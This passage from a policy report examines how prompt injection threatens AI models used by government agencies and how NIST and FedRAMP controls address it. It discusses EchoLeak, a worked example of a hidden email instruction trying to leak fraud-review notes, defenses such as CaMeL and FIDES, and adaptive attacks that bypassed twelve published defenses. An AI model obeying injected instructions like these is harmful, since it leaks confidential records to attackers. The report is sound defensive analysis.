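All of these are in NIST's moderate baseline, so an organization could have implemented every one and still been exposed. The match with AC-6 is also debatable, because Copilot needed to read the employee's mail, including mail from outsiders, to do its job. The danger arose when that mail and confidential files contributed to the same answer, which is a problem of information flow, the subject of AC-4.

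### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

The official record of EchoLeak describes it as "Ai command injection" and lists it under a general category for injection flaws. The best-known flaw of this kind is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. If the permit office's website pasted an applicant's name straight into a database command, a carefully written "name" could delete the applications.

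Programmers have a reliable remedy, the parameterized query. The program gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database parses the command before filling in the blank, so it treats anything in the blank as a name.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C explains that a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. It makes no internal distinction between the developer's instructions and an applicant's letter. Developers can train a model to favor instructions from certain sources, or mark which text is data, but the model may still follow instructions in the letter. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy."

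Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then set aside. David C advises being suspicious of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

His argument is about the model, though, and a system around the model can still keep instructions and data apart. Two recent designs do this, much like a parameterized query.

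### Least privilege for an assistant

AC-6 limits the damage an injected instruction can do. David C suggests judging that damage by assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. Under that assumption, a summarizer that can only read one attachment could at worst produce a bad summary.

Least privilege is harder to apply to a general assistant, because its task is to find things across a person's mail and files. Removing that access would remove the reason for having the assistant. David C cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading an applicant's letter would then have only the applicant's access.

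AC-6 doesn't include this rule. An agency usually grants permissions to an account, and they stay the same whether the assistant has just read a memo from the director or a letter from a stranger. The system can only adjust permissions based on what the assistant has read if it keeps track of what that was.

### Labels and a blocked reply

Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data. One label records integrity, meaning whether the source is trusted. Another records confidentiality, often as a list of the people who may read the data. When the assistant combines several sources, the result is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read every source may read the result.

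Suppose a caseworker at the permit office asks an AI assistant to answer the day's email. One applicant's email contains a hidden instruction to include the office's fraud-review notes in the reply. Only the caseworker and her supervisor may read those notes.

1. The assistant reads the email, which gets the label (untrusted, {caseworker, applicant}).
2. The model follows the hidden instruction and opens the notes, labeled (trusted, {caseworker, supervisor}). The caseworker has access, so the system allows this.
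3. The model drafts a reply from both. Its readers are {caseworker, applicant} ∩ {caseworker, supervisor} = {caseworker}, and its full label is (untrusted, {caseworker}).
4. The model tries to send the reply to the applicant. The system compares the recipient with the permitted readers, finds that the applicant is not among them, and blocks the message.

The block works even if no one recognizes the hidden instruction, and it would work equally well if the model had included the notes by mistake. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a similar example, in which an assistant answering ordinary mail nearly sends early sales figures to a curious colleague.

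The same rule can block harmless messages. If the assistant tried to send the draft to the supervisor, the system would stop it because the supervisor was not a recipient of the applicant's email. The caseworker would have to approve the message, or the office would have to label incoming applications as readable by all staff who handle them.

The office also has to decide how strict to be. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic policies. Under "trusted action," the system permits a tool call if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it. Under "permitted flow," it permits a call that sends data if every recipient may read that data. In the paper's tests, the system could send a message that satisfied either policy. That would let the caseworker deliberately send the notes to the applicant, provided the assistant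 had read nothing untrusted first. If nobody may send the notes outside, the office has to require permitted flow every time.

With simple labeling, once the model has read one outside email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, so an assistant could become almost useless by its second task. CaMeL and FIDES address this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions.

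### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It uses two language models with different roles, a pattern Willison had proposed two years earlier. If the caseworker asked it to send her supervisor a summary of the latest application, CaMeL would work as follows.

1. A privileged model sees only the caseworker's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program: fetch the application, summarize it, send the summary to the supervisor.
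2. A separate interpreter runs the program. It stores the application in a variable, which the privileged model never reads.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The interpreter stores this in another variable.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks where its contents came from and whether the office's policy allows them to go to the supervisor.

The system fixes the program's commands before the attacker's text arrives, as in a parameterized query. A hidden instruction in the application can still corrupt the summary, and data can determine which of several prepared branches the program follows, but neither can add a step.

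This protection weakens when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to query a database and another to send messages. Each used CaMeL. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted until it included it in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and planned an extra email to the outsider.

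The researchers propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 percent with the separate channels. They ran CaMeL without its policies on where data may go, so the figures measure only the effect of separating plans from data. The 0.2 percent figure also understates the risk, because the database attack shows that an attacker who knows the design can get through.

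*ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival defense, found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defenses that only filter text or modify the prompt.

### FIDES

Microsoft's design, FIDES, also keeps untrusted text in variables, but its planner works one step at a time and can adjust to what it finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) illustrates the design with a request to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one asks for a meeting.

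1. FIDES fetches the emails and puts the untrusted parts in variables. The planner sees the variables' names but not their contents.
2. The planner has a quarantined model check for a meeting request, and the system restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer. It is technically untrusted, but one bit has no room for an instruction.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a new variable.
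5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The office has to allow the one-bit answer as an exception to its policy. An attacker could still make a false meeting appear, but could not turn the task into a search for confidential files. The planner can also read a variable in full, but its later actions then count as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. The version they tested left out the restricted yes-or-no answers. The table shows results with GPT-4o. The basic agent reads everything directly, and the percentages show the share of tasks completed without an attack.

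| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks on both agents, and the variables mainly helped FIDES remain useful while the checks were on. The zeros come from a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring counted 20 successful attacks against the basic agent with checks and three against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues excluded calls that the system had blocked, actions that their policies allowed, and attacks that only changed text. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policy, though attackers may still have achieved something.

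Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest, but a simple average of the four columns falls from 84 percent for the unprotected agent to 50 percent for FIDES with checks. Better models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent. Some failures were also intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

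Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair because companies rarely let an unprotected agent act alone. Such an agent normally needs a person's approval for each important action, while a labeled system needs approval only when it cannot establish that an action complies with the policy. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their planner, which is given the policies in advance, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

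The system asks for fewer approvals partly because a user can endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten actions. But a user could easily endorse an email that contains an instruction hidden in white text. The experiments included no attacks and assumed the user would approve, so they measured how often the system asks for approval but didn't test how well users judge the requests.

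### What the labels do not cover

A malicious email can still make a summary false or empty. If the caseworker decides an application from that summary, the attacker may get the permit without the system breaking any rule. An outsider may also learn something from which actions the assistant takes, or how long they take. FIDES blocks direct transfers of data but not these indirect signals.

The labels have to be correct. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, and marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attackers could use. An agency has no benchmark that lists the attacks it will face. If it marks a shared folder as trusted and a contractor can write to it, the system will treat the contractor's instructions as if they came from the agency.

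Another possible gap is that Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as harmless and check policies only before calls to tools. In EchoLeak, the data left when the user's program displayed an answer, so a system with this default could have missed the leak. FIDES can check answers too, and Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, but the agency has to know that displaying text can send data out.

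### What AC-4 and AC-6 require

AC-4 requires a system to enforce approved rules for how information flows within it and to connected systems. The agency writes the rules, and neither the control statement nor the moderate baseline requires labels on individual documents. An office could therefore meet AC-4 with a firewall between two networks and never consider what happens inside the assistant. AC-4(1), which bases decisions on the security attributes of information, is much closer to FIDES, but no baseline includes it.

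Under AC-6, which limits access to what a task needs, an assessor has little reason to object to a mail assistant with access to its user's mail, even though EchoLeak needed little more than that access. NIST's draft discussion of AC-6 mentions AI agents but does not say that an agent should lose privileges after reading untrusted text.

The permit office could close much of this gap without a new control. Under AC-4, it could require that text derived from a restricted record go only to people allowed to read that record, and it could treat displaying an answer as sending it if the display can contact an outside server. It could add AC-4(1) by tailoring.

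The assessor should then test the rule without relying on the model. If a tester sends a malicious email and the model ignores it, the tester learns nothing about whether the rule works. A better test is to call the mail tool directly with text from the fraud-review notes, as the model would if the attack succeeded, and confirm that the system blocks the call.

### Use in 2026

Companies have begun to put these ideas into products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company had added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. It warns that the framework treats data from a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. For an agency, treating unlabeled data as untrusted and private would be much safer. Microsoft and GitHub also added labels to the server that connects agents to GitHub, the code-sharing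 site, and experimental checks to GitHub's Copilot command-line interface, though those checks do not yet cover every tool.

GitHub's service for automated workflows relies more on separation. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes running each agent in an isolated container with firewalled internet access. The agent can only read, and a separate component with write permission makes the changes the agent proposes, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft of 1 October. Project owners can also have a gateway remove content from people they don't trust before it reaches the model, and log what it removes. This filtering suits a software project that can ignore strangers, but not the permit office, which has to read its applicants' letters.

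Google Cloud's platform for business agents uses a different kind of check. It compares an agent's proposed actions with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language, according to *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* (UMass). Such rules are easier to write than labels, but interpreting them probably requires another model, which an attacker might also deceive.

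Even a layered system's security depends on its settings. A guide from the software vendor Aident, *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, reports that the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub's automated workflows, in July 2026. In the attack, a public post steered an agent that could also read private projects and publish comments. The guide suggests settings that limit the agent to the current project, so that it cannot read and publish other projects' secrets.

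## Twelve published defenses under adaptive attack, and what compliance can assure

EchoLeak got past Microsoft's existing filters against injected instructions. Such filters often do well in tests, as do most published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and several other institutions, tested twelve of these defenses against adaptive attacks. They bypassed all twelve, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

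### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The developers had usually tested their defenses against a fixed list of attacks that had worked on earlier models, or with automated methods that weren't adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees the result of each attempt, revises the attack and has plenty of computing power. They used gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, automated search and human competitors, choosing the methods they thought most likely to succeed against each defense. They also checked the successes by hand, because automated scoring can count failed attacks as successes.

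Some of the defenses add markers or reminders to the prompt, and others train the model on examples of attacks. A third group uses a separate detector to screen text, and the rest rely on a check that is supposed to be secret from the attacker. The table shows results on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for FIDES, for the seven defenses that operate outside the model. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard injection.

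| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
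| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The other five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, and the adaptive search raised that rate to 96 percent. Attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers, two defenses against jailbreaks, succeeded 98 and 100 percent of the time. StruQ and Data Sentinel failed in every case tested.

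The GPT-5 Mini results are the most instructive for an assessor. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a defense, so a tester who used only that attack would have concluded that all eight configurations were perfectly secure. But the adaptive search could beat each of them in roughly half the scenarios or more.

The human competition offered $20,000 in prizes, and its more than 500 participants collectively beat all 40 challenges. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The participants collectively succeeded in all 29, and the best individual succeeded in 75 percent. But most individual submissions failed. For example, only 1.1 percent succeeded against one version of GPT-5 protected by MELON.

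The study deliberately favored the attacker. When attacking detectors, the search received the detector's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort a real attacker would need. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They left out CaMeL and similar designs, which plan their actions before reading untrusted text, because the attacks would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is therefore strong evidence against defenses that depend on a model recognizing or resisting an attack, but not against every safeguard.

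### Newer models in 2026

Newer models resist injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it. Participants broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to aim for, so an attacker without that information would probably do worse with the same number of attempts.

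*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar overall rate from an earlier competition, with more than 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3 percent. That average included many poor attempts, however, and the attacks in a benchmark made from the successful ones worked nearly 100 percent of the time across all the agents tested.

Developers' own figures from the summer of 2026 are lower still. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a secondary report, puts the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 at 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent over 15. OpenAI has trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and uses its attacks to train new models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios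 against the older GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections.

However, The Space Lab gives the same GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0 percent over 15 attempts at indirect injection. The two figures are compatible because they concern different attacks, and OpenAI had trained Sol to resist GPT-Red. But an official's impression of the model would depend heavily on which figure they saw. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a good score on them no longer reveals much.

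Some models are also more vulnerable when an attack is spread over a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 percent of the time in a single message and 24.7 percent over a conversation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6 and 16.2 percent. Three Amazon models in Cisco's tests were instead more vulnerable to single-message attacks. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable.

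### How a low rate grows

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to four of the rates above.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
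| 8.5% | 58.9% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |

If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker needs 139 attempts for a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. A fraud ring that files hundreds of applications with the permit office could make that many attempts without attracting attention, and if it wants a confidential file, it needs only one to work.

Real attempts are not independent. For Claude Opus 5, the formula predicts a rate of about 3.0 percent after 15 attempts, but the reported figure is 2.0 percent. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others, so repeated attempts at the hard ones achieve little. An attacker who learns from failures could do better than the formula predicts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the models did not become safer as people kept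 trying. The table is a rough guide, but it is more useful than the single-attempt rate.

### The longer record of image classifiers

Research on evasion of image classifiers went through the same cycle years earlier. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images and another that used adaptive attacks to circumvent 13 defenses. They consider three approaches more resilient. Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels to the training data, and formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a network's answer will not change. The third, randomized smoothing, adds random noise η to the input many times and returns the most frequent answer:

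g(x) = the class c for which Pr[f(x + η) = c] is highest

For some inputs, this guarantees that g(x + r) = g(x) for every change r whose length is below a certain limit. Even an adaptive attacker would have to exceed that limit to change the output on those inputs.

This puts image classifiers in a better position than language models, though the guarantee covers only changes within a set limit. The phishing sites in the taxonomy's real-world example cropped and masked their images, which could easily exceed that limit. The permit office's classifier reads forms, and changing an answer from "no" to "yes" has no obvious size to measure against a limit. The three approaches also take computing time and usually reduce accuracy, and formal verification does not yet scale to the largest networks. Vassilev and colleagues still regard resisting evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem.

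### What the assessor finds out

Under SP 800-53A, an assessor can use three methods. The assessor can examine documents, mechanisms or activities; interview the people responsible; and test a mechanism by running it under specified conditions and comparing its behavior with what the agency expects.

Suppose the permit office puts a detector in front of its summarizer and reports it under SI-10, the control on input validation. The assessor examines the detector's settings, interviews an administrator about who updates it, and tests it by uploading 50 letters containing known injections. The detector stops them all. The assessor has used all three methods properly, and SI-10 passes. PIGuard would have passed a similar test, since the fixed attack never succeeded against it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the adaptive search beat it in 71 percent of scenarios.

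The assessor also chooses how deep and broad the assessment will be. At the basic level of coverage, according to NIST, the assessor looks at a representative sample of the relevant objects. This works well for user accounts, because they don't change to avoid the assessor, but it works badly for attacks. A representative sample shows how the detector handles typical letters, but an attacker will look for an unusual one that gets through.

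NIST describes its assessment procedures as customizable, so an assessor could ask for a harder test that uses an adaptive attack, but an agency can comply without one.

### The argument step by step

These findings support an argument that compliance gives little assurance against some attacks:

1. An authorizing official relies on evidence that controls are in place and effective.
2. For some attacks, including prompt injection, no known safeguard reliably holds against an adaptive attacker.
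3. The usual evidence shows that a safeguard exists and stops known attacks, which is also true of many safeguards that adaptive attackers can beat.
4. Such evidence is therefore weak evidence of protection against an adaptive attacker.

The first premise simply describes the Risk Management Framework. NIST largely concedes the second. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues write of indirect prompt injection that "current mitigations do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques." More generally, they say many mitigations "are empirical in nature and lack theoretical or provable guarantees." They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behavior. Training that makes the behavior rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. When NIST released an earlier edition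 of the taxonomy, it said publicly that developers had "no foolproof defense."

The second premise has exceptions. Information-flow control can block a forbidden transfer even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions, and randomized smoothing provides its guarantee within a set limit. The premise is most convincing for safeguards that rely on a model or detector to recognize the attack, and it applies similarly to backdoor scanners.

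The argument depends most on the third premise. That premise depends on current practice, and a better test would weaken it. Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it would look different if the claim were false. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack gave a result of zero for every configuration, so it could not distinguish a secure system from an insecure one.

SI-10 and the authorization as a whole still have value despite this conclusion. If the assessor confirms that the summarizer's account cannot open the fraud-review notes, that remains strong evidence that the summarizer cannot reveal them, whatever an attacker writes in a letter.

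### Accepted risk, software flaws and limited damage

An authorizing official never certifies that a system has no flaws. The official accepts residual risk, and can accept the risk of prompt injection like any other. But to accept a risk sensibly, the official needs some idea of its size, or at least to know that nobody has measured it. A finding that SI-10 is satisfied, with no further explanation, suggests that the risk is small. The official's role in accepting risk therefore supports authorization as a procedure, but it also strengthens the case for telling the official more.

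Another reply is that ordinary software has unknown flaws and faces adaptive attackers too. Agencies authorize web browsers and operating systems every year knowing that someone will find serious vulnerabilities in them, and no one takes this as proof that authorization is meaningless.

A programmer who finds a database injection flaw can usually remove it with a parameterized query and then check that it is gone, but a developer who trains a model against a successful prompt injection mostly makes that kind of injection less likely to work. Help Net Security reports that one technique discovered by an early version of GPT-Red worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time and on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 percent of the time. This is a large improvement, but a security team would not consider a database flaw fixed if an attack on it still worked one time in twenty.

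Repeating an attack also matters more with a language model than with a database query. A correctly parameterized query handles a malicious input the same way every time, but a language model's answers often vary from one run to the next, so an attack that failed once may work later with no change to the system.

The last difference is that with a well-maintained browser, the official knows that flaws probably exist but not where they are, and the agency can reasonably wait for a patch. With prompt injection, the official knows in advance which component will fail and roughly how, and no patch will end the problem. The agency can therefore design the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, as Vassilev and colleagues suggest.

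The strongest reply, which follows from that advice, is that controls such as AC-3 and AC-6 can limit the consequences even if attacks succeed, and that an assessor can test those controls conclusively. The official then relies on evidence about permissions, and the detector is an extra layer whose failure would do limited harm.

This reply works when the harm requires an action that the system can block, but not when the model's answer itself causes the harm, as when the helicopter model labels a failing gearbox healthy. In that case, the agency needs a person or a second source of information to check the answer, and the official needs to know how often the model can be fooled.

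### Evidence with a stated attacker budget

SP 800-53 already has a control that could produce this evidence: CA-8, penetration testing, in which skilled people attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to NIST's discussion, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, such testing can determine how well a system resists adversaries within constraints such as time, resources and skills. Those constraints amount to an attacker budget. An enhancement, CA-8(1), calls for an independent team, which STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* defines as one free from conflicts of interest over the system's development or operation. Both are only in the high baseline, so the permit office would have to add them by tailoring.

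CA-8 alone would not be enough. *CA - Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, a public copy of NIST's assessment procedures, lists the penetration test report among the documents to examine for that control. An assessor could confirm that the report exists without asking whether the testers attacked the model. The security plan should therefore specify what the test must include.

The plan for the permit office might require two outside testers who know how the detector works and can see each result. They would have two weeks and 3,000 attempts, by hand and with automated tools, to make the summarizer follow a hidden instruction. The report would give the model version, the success rate, the share of scenarios the testers eventually broke, and the number of attempts before the first success. It would also describe what each successful attack achieved, since a misleading summary and a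 stolen file require different responses.

If all 3,000 attempts failed, and each was a fair sample of what a similar attacker would try, the office could be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate was below 0.1 percent. This result is useful but modest, because at a rate of 0.1 percent, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would still have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A more inventive attacker might also have a higher success rate. Nasr and colleagues similarly write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken."

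The number of attempts can also mislead. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that more successful attacks may just be the same attack repeated, so the report should group attacks by method. Cisco similarly recommends publishing success rates for each strategy, because models differ widely in which strategies they resist.

Few agencies would have the resources to run such a test for every model, but they could share some of the work. Dziemian and colleagues have published the software for their competition, though they withheld most of the successful attacks. CAISI, the NIST center that tests AI models, will receive data from the competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. An agency with access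 to those attacks could use them to rule out a weak model with little effort. A model that withstood them would still need an adaptive test in the agency's own system, because attackers will tailor their methods to that system. The agency would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

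## Commercial language models authorized for government use

Agencies usually reach a commercial language model through a cloud service, so the supplier holds much of the evidence an authorizing official needs. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs, reviews a cloud service once, and agencies reuse the results in their own decisions.

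The traditional route, Rev5, follows the controls in SP 800-53. The provider hires an outside assessor, finds an agency sponsor and submits a package that can run to thousands of pages, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). In March 2025 GSA announced a faster route, 20x, which needs no sponsor. The provider shows that it meets "key security indicators", which are short statements of results, and automates many of the checks. FedRAMP prefers this route and will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

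In May 2026 FedRAMP renamed its decision a "certification" and replaced its impact levels with classes. Class B corresponds roughly to low impact, C to moderate and D to high, while A is a new entry level. The new name more clearly distinguishes FedRAMP's decision from an ATO, which each agency still has to issue for its own use of the service.

### Priority for conversational AI

On 12 August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers (CIOs) urgently asked FedRAMP to put conversational AI services first, according to GSA (2025). Six days later FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to services meant for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service must:

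- have business features such as single sign-on, role-based access control and real-time analytics
- guarantee data separation, so that model information from training on a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise
- have demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the CIO council
- be available through GSA's main contract program
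- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

None of these criteria mentions poisoning, extraction or prompt injection. Data separation comes closest, since it offers some protection against extraction. If a provider trained a model on one agency's documents, data separation would prevent other customers from querying that model to extract them. The agency's own staff could still do so, including those not cleared to read the documents.

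The criteria only determined which services went first, and each still had to pass an assessment. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists the current indicators with related controls from SP 800-53. None of the indicators mentions AI models or attacks on them, though many of the related controls are useful. On 13 October 2026 FedRAMP linked AC-6(8) to its indicator on least privilege, SC-7(10) to the one on network traffic, and SA-11(2) to the one on supply chains. NIST's moderate baseline includes none of these three.

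FedRAMP did not reword the indicators to match, so a provider could probably satisfy them without examining its model. For example, FedRAMP links SI-10 (input validation) to indicators on network traffic, attack surface and secure development, but none of these mentions prompts. It does not link CA-8 (penetration testing) to any indicator, although its other rules may call for such testing.

FedRAMP (2026) reports that assessors in the 20x pilot for moderate-impact services also "faced a lack of clarity regarding the necessary depth and coverage of testing". For a language model, the depth chosen could determine whether an assessor tries a few known prompt injections or an adaptive attack.

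### Certified services

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise became the first service on the priority list in September 2025. Perplexity was the second, as Nazzaro (2025) reported that November in *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*. The table shows where five suppliers stood in early November 2026, except for the Grok entry, which dates from April. It is based mainly on FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

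| Service | FedRAMP status |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | 20x pilot certification, Class C |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Full 20x certification, Class C |
| Google's Gemini for Government | 20x pilot certification, Class B |
| Anthropic products | In process under 20x |
| xAI's Grok Enterprise for Government | Seeking High under the traditional route |

A pilot certification provides less assurance than a full one. According to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*, the final rules added requirements that the pilot lacked. Perplexity held a pilot certification before it met the added requirements.

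FedRAMP's public listing for ChatGPT shows one agency authorization letter. That count may understate how many agencies use it, since FedRAMP acknowledges that it lacks good data on the use of pilot-certified products.

Grok is taking a slower route to authorization. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reported that the Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application, which involves more than 400 controls and could take a couple of years.

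### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, in December 2025 with Gemini for Government as the only model service. On 31 August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. By then the platform had attracted more than 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million personnel, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

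The Pentagon assigns cloud services its own impact levels, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. It can reuse FedRAMP evidence but adds its own requirements, so a FedRAMP certification alone does not give a service a Pentagon impact level. The department has accredited ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government at Impact Level 5 (IL5) for controlled unclassified information, which needs specific safeguards.

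Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Gemini is also cleared for IL5. Google's own documents give different levels. At the launch, Google Cloud (2025) described its underlying cloud as authorized at FedRAMP High and IL5, but its *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, last reviewed in July 2026, covers FedRAMP High and IL4. The guidance may concern a different deployment from the one on GenAI.mil. FedRAMP's 20x listing puts Gemini for Government in Class B. An official should therefore ask which features and which deployment each label covers.

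Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) cites a former defense official who said that models for GenAI.mil go through security testing involving the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency. The article does not specify which attacks the testers tried, what the results were, or whether the models went through the department's Assess Only process.

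An organization can set stricter limits than the accreditation does. The Navy and Marine Corps had to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April 2026, but Navy guidance prohibits entering personally identifiable or protected health information into it. A Navy clinic is therefore not allowed to use the platform to summarize a patient's file.

The platform is useful for serious work even without such data. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers, a task that would normally take a much larger staff six to nine months. A planner who relies on many documents from different sources is more likely to encounter one that contains a hidden instruction.

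### What the authorization leaves to the agency

OpenAI (2026) writes that agencies can use its service "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions". Its Trust Portal, a site where agencies can review security evidence, also sets out which responsibilities it shares with them. The exact division depends on the service, but it would typically look like this:

| Part of the system | Provider's side | Agency's side |
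|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Servers, encryption, staff access, patches | Using the authorized version of the service |
| Model | Training, storage and updates | Deciding whether it resists attacks well enough for the task |
| Connected data | Protecting data inside the service | Choosing which records the model may read |
| Tools | Tools that come with the service | Tools the agency adds, and their permissions |
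| Users | Sign-on and role functions | Assigning roles and removing old accounts |

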